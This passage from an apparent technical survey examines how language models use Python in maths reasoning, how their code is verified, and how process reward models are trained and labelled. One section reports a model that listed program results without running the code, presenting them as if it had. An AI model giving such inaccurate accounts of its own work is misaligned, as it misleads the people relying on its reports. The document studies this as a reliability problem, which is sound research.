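The benefit of Python also depends on the subject. Bai and colleagues compared models with and without code on AIME 2024 and OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Accuracy was substantially higher with code in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, but only slightly higher in geometry. Further training with Python didn't close this gap. They explain that geometry depends more on setting up the figure correctly than on precise calculation. If a model assigns the wrong coordinates to a point, Python will still calculate a distance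 from them exactly, but the distance will be wrong for the original figure.

### Computation in place of argument

Some errors involve no false calculation and no misreading. The model computes something relevant, gets a correct result and draws a conclusion that the result doesn't support. A well-known example is the formula n² + n + 41. Suppose a model has to decide whether it gives a prime number for every positive whole number n, and it runs this program:

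```python
from sympy import isprime
print(all(isprime(n*n + n + 41) for n in range(1, 40)))
```

The program prints `True` because the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 1 to 39. But for n = 40 it gives 40² + 40 + 41 = 1681, which is 41². The run is correct, but it doesn't justify a model's conclusion that the formula always gives a prime.

Whether the program is enough depends on the question. If the problem had asked only about n from 1 to 39, the same run would have settled it. A wider search helps only when there is a counterexample to find. A program that tests whether n² + n is even will print `True` for any range. A solution that reports only this search gets the right answer but omits the reason, which is that n² + n = n(n + 1) and one of two consecutive numbers is always even.

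Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, studied whether access to Python encourages models to replace arguments with computation, which they call tool-induced myopia. They built a benchmark, PYMATH, from 1,679 competition problems for which a language model had judged Python useful but not sufficient. They tested seven models on 1,000 of these problems, both with and without Python.

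Besides accuracy, the researchers used three measures of reasoning, all restricted to solutions with correct answers. For the first, GPT-5 compared each model's two solutions to the same problem and chose the one with fewer errors. The second was the share of steps in the reference solution that the model's solution left out. For the third, a process reward model rated each step of the solutions. The table's arrows run from the result without Python to the result with it, and all figures are percentages.

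| Model | Accuracy | Comparisons won by the Python version | Reference steps missing | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 41.4 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 93.0 → 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 45.6 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 88.6 → 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 50.9 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 73.6 → 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 44.0 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 57.5 → 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 47.3 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 65.0 → 68.5 |
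| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 45.4 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 81.5 → 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 58.6 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 77.9 → 57.8 |
| Average | 37.8 → 43.3 | 47.6 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 76.7 → 71.1 |

On average, Python raised accuracy by 5.5 points, while all three measures of reasoning got slightly worse. With Python, the models made fewer mistakes in arithmetic and algebra but more in logic, assumptions and choice of method. The share of solutions without any error fell.

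There are several exceptions. GPT-4.1-mini became less accurate with Python, and Gemini 2.0 Flash got a higher score from the reward model. Most importantly, GPT-5's comparisons favored the Python versions of solutions by o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models that gained the most accuracy (19.3 and 12.5 points). Only the share of missing steps rose for all seven models, and a missing step is not always a fault, because a solution may use a different method from the reference or run a program that checks every case.

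The measures may also be unreliable. GPT-5 judged every solution, including its own, and code in a solution can reveal which version used Python. Among solutions written without Python, the reward model scored those from GPT-5, the most accurate model, lowest and those from GPT-4.1-mini highest. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues note that such reward models struggle with long, complex reasoning.

In one study, solutions with more calls to Python tended to have worse reasoning. But harder problems probably require more calls, so this doesn't show that the calls caused the worse reasoning.

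A manual review gives more direct evidence of the problem. The researchers examined ten solutions from each model and found that computation replaced argument in 38 of the 70 (54.3%). They had picked solutions that already looked suspicious on the other measures, so the rate for ordinary solutions is probably much lower.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies with GPT-4.1. The simpler one was an added instruction to treat code results only as hints and derive the solution mathematically. GPT-5 rated the resulting solutions better than the usual Python versions in 52.7% of comparisons, but GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%.

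The other remedy was training on preference pairs. The better solution in each pair came from GPT-4.1 with the added instruction. The model made the worse one by rewriting part of that solution to skip steps and rely on the code's output. Both had the same intermediate and final results, so answer match could not have distinguished them. After training, GPT-5 preferred the new solutions in 58.2% of comparisons, the share of missing steps fell from 49.9% to 46.6%, and accuracy rose slightly to 27.6%. Again, not every measure improved, since the reward model's score fell from 85.9% to 83.3%.

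### When the text and the output disagree

A solution's text can misdescribe the code's method but report its output correctly, as in the faulty coin solution earlier. A model can also misreport the output, which is easier to detect. *Execution-grounded evaluation* describes a model that wrote a program and, without running it, listed results as if it had. The formula in the code was reversed, and the code would actually have given about 4.63 at one of the points. The test still marked the final answer as correct. Running the program and comparing its output with the reported numbers would expose this kind of contradiction.

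A model may read the real output of its code and still not use it. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, had a language model examine more than 32,000 solutions by models trained to use Python. In 40% to 60% of the solutions with wrong answers, the reasoning contradicted the output of the code. In more than half of those cases, the model that wrote the solution kept its own conclusion.

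Sometimes the model ignored a correct output. In one problem, the task was to find the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. Python returned the correct answer, 17, but the model gave the 18 it had reached in its reasoning. For each of four models on each of four datasets, at least 15% of the wrong answers followed a correct output that the model had ignored.

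These figures depend on the accuracy of the language model that examined the solutions. Looking only at wrong answers also makes models seem to reject correct code output more often than they do, because a model that accepts correct output will usually answer correctly, which excludes its solution from the sample.

Xu and colleagues tried to predict when the output deserved trust from the probabilities that the model had assigned to its code. A model writes code in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If p₁, …, pₙ are the highest probabilities at each of the n tokens in a program, the confidence score is their geometric mean:

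C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If C was at least 0.96, the system added a sentence telling the model to believe the output. Otherwise it told the model to reconsider. For example, a program of 50 tokens, 48 with probability 0.99 and two with probability 0.5, has a C of about 0.963 and passes. If one more token drops from 0.99 to 0.5, C falls to about 0.950 and the program fails. The method raised average accuracy on five sets of problems by 4.1 to 7.5 points, depending on the model. But C measures only the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its code, and these can be high even when the model has misread the problem.

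Other models have the opposite problem and accept false results from Python. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems and secretly changed the numbers that Python returned. They multiplied or divided each by a factor between 1.01 and 2 and reversed the sign in half of the problems. The models used the false result in their final answer in 35.5% of cases. The rate was still 33.5% on problems they could solve without Python.

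The rate ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano, which solved 93.6% of the problems without Python. Much larger errors, by factors of up to 101, still got through in 24.5% of cases. In some solutions, the model questioned the result and even mentioned the correct value, then gave the false one as its answer without a warning.

The two studies are compatible, though they used different models, and Xu and colleagues studied real outputs while Yang and colleagues studied false ones. A working interpreter would rarely return such false results, but a faulty program can give the model an equally wrong number. In both studies, models often failed to tell whether the text or the output was right. This matters for training data because code that runs without errors does not show that the final answer came from the code. A trajectory in which the model ignored a correct output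 passes the same check as one in which it used the output properly.

### Which uses of code go with right answers

The way a model uses code might predict whether its answer is correct better than a clean run does. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) compared three models on a set of symbolic problems. Qwen3-8B solved 66.5% of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 36.2% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 10.3%. A language model then labelled four kinds of behaviour in their solutions: checking results, abandoning a failed approach, working backwards from the goal and dividing the problem into parts.

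The strongest model showed all four behaviours most often. It abandoned a failed approach in 44% of its solutions, compared with 9% and 7% for the other two. It checked results and worked backwards in at least 96%. Dividing the problem into parts was common in all three models, so it is less useful for explaining their success. But three models are a small sample, and they differ in many other ways. The comparison also doesn't show that a given model's solutions are more likely to be right when they include these behaviours.

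Payoungkhamdee and colleagues therefore tested the behaviours in training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite a set of trajectories to include these behaviours, then fine-tuned three models on the original or rewritten trajectories. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a 500-problem subset of MATH.

| Model | Original trajectories | Rewritten trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 33.9% | 36.8% |
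| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 33.1% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.1% | 45.1% |

After the models were trained further with reinforcement learning, the rewritten examples again helped the first two and hurt the third, Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B had already been trained extensively in reasoning, and the rewritten examples may have disrupted reasoning patterns that worked. In a separate test, an earlier version of the model without that extensive training did benefit from the rewritten examples.

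Checking results is the behaviour closest to verification, but a program can get this label even if its check is poor. The program described earlier that rounded 75.625 down to 75 was meant as a final check, but it relied on the same faulty assumptions as the derivation it was checking.

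## Checks written separately from the solution

A model can write code to carry out a step of its solution, or to test a result it already has. Suppose a problem asks for every x with √(x + 7) = x − 5. Squaring both sides leads to x² − 11x + 18 = 0, and code that carries out the next step solves this equation and returns 2 and 9. Code that tests the result puts both values back into the original equation:

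```python
for x in [2, 9]:
    print(x, (x + 7)**0.5 == x - 5)
```

The interpreter returns:

```
2 False
9 True
```

For x = 2, the left side is 3 and the right side is −3, so 2 is not a solution but a value introduced by squaring. The test catches this because it uses the original equation. If the model had substituted into x² − 11x + 18 instead, both values would have passed.

A model can also test a formula by brute force on a small case. The formula (k + 1)/(n + 1), which gave the right answer to the coin problem by accident, fails for two tosses. Three of the four possible sequences have at most 1 head, so the probability is 3/4, but the formula gives 2/3. A model can also write a second program that uses a different method. To count the divisors of 196, one program can use the factorisation 2² × 7² and another can try every number from 1 to 196, and both return 9.

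### Self-verification with GPT-4 Code Interpreter

In 2023, *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter* introduced code-based self-verification, an early method of this kind. The model received a one-sentence prompt to solve the problem step by step with code and then verify its answer with code. It gave its answer if the verdict was "True", and was meant to revise the solution and check again if the verdict was "False". A third verdict, "Uncertain", meant the model had found no good way to check, and it gave its answer anyway.

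Prompting the model to verify its answers with code raised accuracy on MATH from 69.7% to 73.5%. Asking it to verify them in words instead did not help, with accuracy at 69.3%. The code prompt also made the model run more code overall, which may account for part of the gain. Number theory gained the most, at 8.4 points, while geometry gained 0.6.

The researchers then sampled 16 solutions per problem and let the verdicts weight a vote. The score of an answer a was

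Score(a) = w_T n_T + w_U n_U + w_F n_F

where n_T, n_U and n_F count the solutions that gave this answer with each verdict, and the weights w usually satisfy w_T > w_U > w_F. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, two "True" solutions score 2 and beat four "False" solutions, which score 0.8. Accuracy rose to 84.3%, though much of that gain probably came from the voting itself.

The most useful result for training data is that about 96% of the answers the model had verified as "True" were right, compared with about 74% of all answers. But the check may explain only part of this difference, because the model may find it easier to complete a check on easy problems, which it usually answers correctly anyway. A "False" verdict is harder to interpret because the model sometimes changed a rejected answer without checking the new one, leaving the old verdict attached to the new answer. The researchers suggested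 using the method to build more accurate datasets but did not test this.

### Translating each step into code

Tan, Mo and Zhang (2026), in *Code Consistency Preference Optimization*, proposed checking every step instead of only the answer. Their method, published in September 2026, translates each step into code, runs the code K times and computes a score:

σ = (number of successful runs) / K

A run succeeds if the code executes and gives the expected output. The method keeps a step if its score is above a threshold.

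Repeating the runs adds no information because Tan and colleagues fix the random seeds, so the same code always gives the same output and the score can only be 0 or 1. Elsewhere in the paper, they define the score as how often a step appears among five alternative responses from Claude Code. That measures agreement between models' responses and isn't an execution check.

The paper also doesn't explain where the expected output comes from, and assumes that any step that passes is valid. The source is clearer in an earlier method, *MathCoder2* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which had a model read mathematical texts, extract the conditions and stated result of each calculation, and write Python to reproduce that result. The code was kept only if its output matched the stated result, which left 2.7 billion of 3.1 billion tokens. This filter compares the text with the code, so it can catch a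 miscalculation in either. But a false condition in the text can carry over into the code, and the model wrote down the result before it wrote the program.

Tan and colleagues choose their threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a filter's error rate using examples with known verdicts. Their theory closely follows Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, who had people judge whether the steps were correct. For each of n judged solutions, one finds how strict the filter must be to leave only correct steps. Setting the filter strict enough for a share 1 − α of these solutions gives, for a new solution from the same source,

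1 − α ≤ P(all remaining steps are correct) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

With 99 judged solutions and α = 0.1, the probability is between 90% and 91%. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the judgements. Tan and colleagues replace the human judges with code execution, so their version guarantees that the remaining steps usually pass the execution check but does not protect against errors that execution misses.

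It is also unclear how the step scores affect training. Tan and colleagues make preference pairs by sampling five responses to each prompt and taking the ones scored highest and lowest by PairRM, a small model trained on human preferences. The paper describes no role for execution in this choice.

The reported results do not show whether the method works. The three main tables of mathematical results contain 50 scores for models trained with it, and all 50 are identical to scores that Lu and colleagues had published two years earlier for models trained in a different way. The comparisons between versions of the method also use some of these scores, so they are not evidence for it either.

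A worked example in the paper shows why a separate check is useful. The solution to 1⅙w = 4⅔ is w = 4, but the steps that the paper presents as consistent lead to 7/6 = 14w, or w = 1/12. Those steps would be correct for 1⅙ ÷ w = 42/3, which suggests a misprint in the problem. Even so, the accompanying analysis describes the change from 4⅔ to 14 as verifiable. Substituting 1/12 into the printed equation would have exposed the mismatch.

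### Training a model to write checks

*UnifiedPlayers* (Liao, Zhao and Cao, September 2026) trains three models together. One writes problems, one solves them with text and Python, and one writes verifiers in Python. Each verifier reads a whole trajectory and returns a pass or fail, along with the first faulty step. The model that writes the verifier is given the problem and the format of a trajectory, but not the solution or the problem writer's answer, so it can't copy a mistake directly from the solution. However, all three models start from the same base model, so they may misread a problem in the same way.

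For each problem, the system samples eight trajectories and four verifiers. It also makes five damaged copies of every trajectory:

| Damage | What changes |
|---|---|
| Changed number | A number in the code changes, and the system runs the code again |
| Missing step | One piece of written reasoning disappears |
| Swapped steps | Two neighbouring steps change places |
| Early ending | A wrong answer replaces the end of the trajectory |
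| Wrong language | The label on a block of code changes, for example from Python to Bash |

The reward for writing a verifier is

r = 0.4a + 0.5d − 0.1s

where a is the share of original trajectories it accepts, d the share of damaged ones it rejects, and s its similarity to the other verifiers. Before the deduction for similarity, a verifier that accepts everything earns 0.4, one that rejects everything earns 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly earns 0.9.

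Over three rounds of training, the share of damaged trajectories that the verifiers rejected rose from 31% to 79%. Their accuracy in telling original from damaged trajectories reached 84.2%, compared with 90.8% for GPT-4o. The solving model's average score on seven sets of mathematical problems was 56.4, compared with 44.0 for the untrained model with Python. Training the verifier writer instead of leaving it unchanged accounted for about 3.3 points. Without the damaged trajectories, the average was 51.6.

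These gains suggest that the verifiers provide a useful training signal, but the 84.2% does not measure how well they recognise correct reasoning. Liao, Zhao and Cao did not check whether the original trajectories were correct, and they note that some of the damage may be harmless. The solving model was only 63.3% accurate at the end of training, so the verifier writer probably earned rewards for accepting many wrong solutions. A verifier can also detect much of the damage without doing any mathematics, because comparing the last output with the final answer catches most early endings and probably many changed numbers. A direct test would use the solving model's own mistakes, with people judging which trajectories are sound.

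Liao, Zhao and Cao point out weaknesses in their own example checks. The check for the problem about the divisors of 196 compares the printed output with the final answer, so it would accept 8 if the program had also printed 8. Another problem asks how many odd numbers, starting from 1, add up to 121. Its check tests only whether N² = 121, so it would accept −11.

In a third problem, the task is to count the battalions of 4 upper-class and 8 lower-class soldiers that can be formed from 5 upper-class and 10 lower-class soldiers. The solution computes C(5,4) × C(10,8) = 225, and one of the checks computes the same product. This check would catch an arithmetic error but not a wrong formula. A more independent check would list all 455 groups of 12 from the 15 soldiers and count those with 4 upper-class and 8 lower-class soldiers.

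### How much agreement is worth

How much a second program adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose that each program is wrong 20% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that an error gives one of ten equally likely wrong values. Both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases. Both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and one time in ten they then give the same wrong value, which makes 0.4%. The share of agreements that are wrong is

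0.004 / (0.64 + 0.004) ≈ 0.6%

Now suppose that half of each program's errors come from a shared misreading that gives both the same wrong value. This happens in 10% of cases. In the other 90%, each program errs independently at a rate of 1/9, which keeps its total error rate at 20%. Both are right in 0.9 × (8/9)² ≈ 71.1% of cases, and they agree on a wrong value by chance in 0.9 × (1/9)² × 1/10 ≈ 0.1%. The share of agreements that are wrong is now

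(0.1 + 0.001) / (0.1 + 0.001 + 0.711) ≈ 12%

The programs are as accurate as before and agree more often, in 81% of cases instead of 64%, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right. Adding a third program with the same misreading and requiring all three to agree raises the share of agreements that are wrong to nearly 14%, because the stricter rule discards some right answers but none of the wrong answers the misreading produces.

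Agreement between programs is also weaker evidence when there are few possible wrong values. With yes-or-no answers, two wrong programs always agree, so about 6% of agreements would be wrong even if their errors were independent.

### Independently written programs

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program for the same task, and a vote decides between the programs' outputs. Software engineers once hoped that programs written separately would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 programs, written separately by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment began.

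Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million new tests and compared its results with those of a carefully tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed, and on two of those tests, eight did. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, only about 126 tests would have had multiple failures.

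About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding made the results wrong in borderline cases. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of 0° and forgot that 180° also counts. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for the shared faults they had examined, which involved programs from both universities. Some parts of the problem were probably just harder than others.

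The experiment does not give a rate for mathematical solutions, because it used only one problem and the programs failed far less often than 20% of the time. It also counted programs as failing together when they failed the same test, even if their wrong outputs differed. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail.

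Language models have made extra versions easy to produce, and *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have started experimenting with them again. Samples from a single model are probably less independent than the students' programs, because they come from the same training. That probably explains some of the wrong reference answers in rStar-Math, which took the answers to its synthetic problems from agreement among GPT-4's samples.

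The self-verification results also suggest, roughly, that errors in the checks were not independent of errors in the solutions. About 4% of the answers verified as "True" were wrong. If each check had been a second solution with the same 26% error rate, and errors had been independent and spread evenly over ten wrong values, only about 1.3% would have been wrong. The comparison is loose because many checks were not second solutions and the real number of plausible wrong values is unknown.

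Using models from different developers may help, but they can find the same problems difficult. Mang and colleagues chose questions on which a small model had reasoned badly, and larger models from three developers sometimes reasoned badly on them too. Without results for ordinary questions, this doesn't show how much the models' errors overlap.

### When a separate check is strong

Separate checks work best when an answer is hard to find but easy to test. Suppose a problem asks for positive whole numbers x and y with x² − 61y² = 1. The smallest solution is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980, which is hard to find by trial and error. One line of Python is enough to test it:

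```python
print(1766319049**2 - 61 * 226153980**2 == 1)
```

The check prints `True`. A wrong pair is very unlikely to pass by accident, and the test comes directly from the problem, so there is little room to misread it. Checks of factorisations, solutions of equations and counterexamples are similar. This may be one reason self-verification helped more in number theory than in geometry, where a check often depends on the same interpretation of the figure as the solution.

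If the problem asks for the smallest solution, though, the same line isn't enough, because it doesn't rule out smaller pairs. Likewise, substituting 9 into √(x + 7) = x − 5 confirms that 9 is a solution but not that it is the only one. Counts and probabilities usually have no direct test, so the model has to calculate them again, preferably by listing cases from the definition instead of using another formula.

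Even a brute-force program repeats a misreading if the model writes it from the same misunderstanding. In the coin problem, a model that has read "at most 2 heads" as "at least 2 heads" can list all 32 sequences, count 26 and confirm its wrong answer of 13/16. Writing the check from the problem alone keeps it from copying mistakes in the solution, but the checking model can still misread the problem itself.

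Most of these checks also test only the answer. A model that guessed 9 in the square-root problem, or reached it through false algebra, would pass the same substitution test as one that solved the equation properly.

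## Learned verifiers compared and combined with execution

Substituting an answer back into the original equation cannot reveal errors in the algebra that produced it, because the interpreter never receives that algebra. A learned verifier can check the algebra, but its accuracy depends heavily on the labels in its training data.

### Scoring solutions and scoring steps

An outcome reward model gives a whole solution one score r between 0 and 1. Developers train it on sampled solutions, each with a label y that usually comes from answer match: 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training reduces the loss

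L = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

A verifier score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. When labels are based only on whether the final answer matches, a program that prints the right number through faulty reasoning is labeled correct, so training raises its score.

A process reward model scores every step. Its loss sums the same expression over the steps, each with its own label. To judge a whole solution, developers multiply the step scores or take the lowest one. Multiplying penalises longer solutions. Ten steps that each score 0.95 give 0.60 and nine give 0.63, so deleting a step can raise the score even if the argument needs that step.

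Zheng (2026) measured this effect in *StrictPRMBench* by adding, to pools of 32 solutions, a copy of one solution with a necessary step missing. Across seven verifiers and two sets of problems, adding the copy changed which solution was selected 9.6 percentage points more often when step scores were multiplied than when they were combined by geometric mean, which corrects for the number of steps. For one of the better verifiers, from Alibaba's Qwen team, the difference was only one or two points and could be due to chance. Still, a developer who filters training data by multiplied scores may favour solutions that skip steps.

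### Labels from people

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label steps as positive, neutral or negative in solutions that a GPT-4-based model had written for MATH problems. For most of the data, the labellers stopped at the first negative step. They could see the final answer but not a worked solution, since that might have biased them towards one method. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

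The researchers mostly chose wrong-answer solutions that their current process reward model had scored highly, because each must contain an error the model had missed. In a test with smaller models, a similar strategy made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient. However, this selection fills the collection mainly with wrong answers, while a developer who has already used answer match to remove those needs to find flawed reasoning behind right answers.

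Lightman and colleagues used the final process reward model to choose among many solutions to each of 500 test problems, and 78.2% of the chosen solutions had the right answer. The model did better than an outcome reward model and majority voting, but the two reward models had different training data. The researchers therefore ran a smaller comparison in which they trained verifiers on identical solutions with three kinds of label: a label for each step, a single label for whether all the steps were right, and a single label for whether the final answer matched the correct one. To save money, they used the large process reward model instead of people to produce the first two kinds.

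Step labels worked best and answer match worst. The two kinds of single label differ mainly on solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so the gap between them suggests that such solutions also damage a verifier's training data.

### Labels from continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human labellers with Monte Carlo labels. A second model, the completer, continues the solution N times from a given step. If aⱼ is the answer of the j-th continuation and a* the reference answer, the step gets one of two labels:

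soft label = (number of continuations with aⱼ = a*) / N

hard label = 1 if at least one aⱼ = a*, otherwise 0

Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step and labelled about 440,000 solutions. The process preference model in rStar-Math uses similar estimates, but only to rank steps against each other.

Both labels measure how easily the completer reaches the answer from a step, not whether the step is true. Suppose a solution to the coin problem includes the step "The number of heads can be 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and these six values are equally likely." The last part is false. Of eight continuations, five might calculate 3/6 = 1/2, two might ignore the step and count sequences to get 16/32, and one might make a mistake. The false step then has a soft label of 7/8 and a hard label of 1. The true step "There are 32 equally likely sequences" might lead to the right answer only six times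 out of eight, because counting sequences takes more work, so its soft label would be lower, at 6/8.

On hard problems, true steps can also be labelled false. If the completer succeeds from a true step only 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43) that all eight continuations fail and the step gets a hard label of 0. Using more continuations would reduce this error but cause more false steps to be labelled true. If a continuation recovers from a false step 5% of the time, the chance that at least one does so is 34% with eight continuations and 96% with 64. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and became less accurate with more.

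Math-Shepherd includes an example from a Hungarian school exam. An arithmetic sequence starts at 18, its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven, and the task is to find the 13th term. An outcome reward model scored a wrong solution at 0.84 and a solution with the right answer, −18, at 0.73. Math-Shepherd's process reward model chose the solution with the right answer. But that solution, as printed, gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30d, where d is the common difference. The correct sum is 108 + 15d, yet the step scored 0.85. Unless this is a misprint, the process reward model missed an algebra error that one line of SymPy would have exposed.

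### How labels affect the verifier

Comparing verifiers on single steps requires solutions in which people have located the errors. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts with doctoral-level training looked for the first wrong step in each solution. The researchers kept a solution only if three experts agreed, and discarded about 30%, probably including many of the hardest cases.

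A verifier has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its score on each of the four sets is

F1 = 2 × E × C / (E + C)

where E is the share of faulty solutions in which it names the right step, and C is the share of fully correct solutions that it passes. A verifier that passes everything scores 0. The formula resembles the balanced F1 score of Pandit and colleagues, but rejecting a faulty solution for the wrong step earns no credit. ProcessBench therefore understates how many faulty solutions a verifier would reject as a filter.

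In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained verifiers on different labels, all starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The table gives each verifier's average F1 across the four sets.

| Source of step labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo labels, Math-Shepherd's public data | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo labels, 860,000 new samples | 40.1 |
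| Model judge, the same 860,000 samples | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 56.5 |
| Agreement between Monte Carlo labels and a model judge | 73.5 |

The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which read each solution to find wrong steps. For the last row, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels placed the first error at the same step. This filter can remove the false coin step if the judge detects that the six values are not equally likely, but it can't remove errors that both methods miss.

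Only the second and third rows isolate the effect of the labels, because they use the same solutions. The other rows also differ in the amount of data, the problems and the models that wrote the solutions. The 73.5 is particularly hard to attribute to the filter. Zhang and colleagues' filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 samples, and the resulting verifier only matched the one that used all the judge's labels. It needed less training data, but there was nothing like a 27-point gain. Zhang and colleagues also filtered 3 million samples, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference.

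On Omni-MATH, the verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found 4.0% of the errors and passed 95.0% of the correct solutions, for an F1 of 7.7, so as a filter it would have accepted nearly everything. The verifier trained on newer Monte Carlo labels found 12.1% of the errors but passed only 54.4% of the correct solutions. One would expect this if many sound steps had been labeled 0 because the completer could not finish the problem. Training on the judge's labels for the same data raised these figures to 22.3% and 95.4%.

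The ranking changed when Zhang and colleagues used the verifiers to choose one of eight solutions. Training on the newer Monte Carlo labels gave an average accuracy of 65.9%, and training on the human labels gave 64.9%. Majority voting did better than both, at 66.2%. But this test counts only final answers, so it penalizes a verifier for correctly rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning. It is therefore a poor way to choose a verifier when the goal is sound reasoning.

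ProcessBench contains many solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Among solutions with right answers, the share with a wrong step was 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Answer matching would accept all 521 of these flawed solutions. Zhang and colleagues' results imply that the verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in about 4% of them, the one trained on human labels in 33%, and the one trained with agreement filtering in 56%.

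We can use these figures to estimate how much a learned verifier adds after answer match. Omni-MATH has 500 solutions with right answers, of which 241 are sound. The agreement-filtered verifier passes 83% of the sound ones, or 200. It locates the error in 56% of the other 259, so it passes at most 114 of them. Precision improves from 48% to at least 64%, but up to 36% of the accepted solutions are still flawed.

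A suitably prompted general model can outperform a specially trained verifier. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 78.3 for the 72-billion-parameter version of the agreement-filtered verifier. Since o1-mini dates from 2024, current reasoning models probably score too close to the maximum for ProcessBench to distinguish them well.

### A verifier that writes and runs code

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, gave a process reward model its own Python interpreter. For each step, the model writes an analysis in words and then a program to test the step. The interpreter runs the program, and the model reads the output before it answers "Yes" or "No". The step's score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes".

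To check the false step about coin flips, the program could list all 32 sequences and count how many have each number of heads. It would print 1, 5, 10, 10, 5 and 1, so the six possible head counts are not equally likely. This tests a claim made in text, which the solver's own program may never do. The check still depends on the verifier identifying the claim and translating it correctly into code.

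Zhao and colleagues also changed the Monte Carlo labels. They compared the success rate of continuations after a step, M_after, with the rate before it, M_before:

P = M_after / M_before

A step counted as good if P, the success rate of continuations after the step divided by the rate before it, was at least 0.8. If 60% of continuations succeed before a step and 30% after it, P is 0.5 and the step counts as bad, although its hard label would be 1. Labeling steps this way raised the verifier's score on ProcessBench from 73.2 to 75.2. It would not catch the false coin step, because that step makes the right answer easier to reach.

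A larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote the analyses and programs for the training data. The researchers discarded a solution if any of its labels disagreed with QwQ-32B's verdicts. This removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples.

They then tested which parts of the method mattered. All the versions in this table have 7 billion parameters, and the last column gives the average F1 on ProcessBench.

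| In the training data | Written during the check | Code run? | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | Verdict only | – | 60.0 |
| Code | Code | No | 64.2 |
| Code | Code | Yes | 69.6 |
| Analysis | Analysis | – | 78.8 |
| Analysis and code | Code | No | 61.5 |
| Analysis and code | Code | Yes | 66.5 |
| Analysis and code | Analysis | – | 79.3 |
| Analysis and code | Analysis and code | No | 79.9 |
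| Analysis and code | Analysis and code | Yes | 80.5 |

Running the code can be compared directly with not running it, because the verifier is otherwise the same. Execution added 5.4 points for the verifier trained only on code and 0.6 for the full version. The gap between 60.0 and the other scores is harder to interpret, because the versions that write something average their verdicts over eight samples, and averaging alone raised the full version from 75.2 to 80.5. The 60.0 is also the score Zhao and colleagues report for a single verdict.

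The gain of 0.6 may be small because few step errors are calculation errors. Most might come from the choice of method, an unjustified assumption or a misreading, where a program usually helps less. Another possible explanation is that the written analysis already repeats the arithmetic, so execution finds few additional errors.

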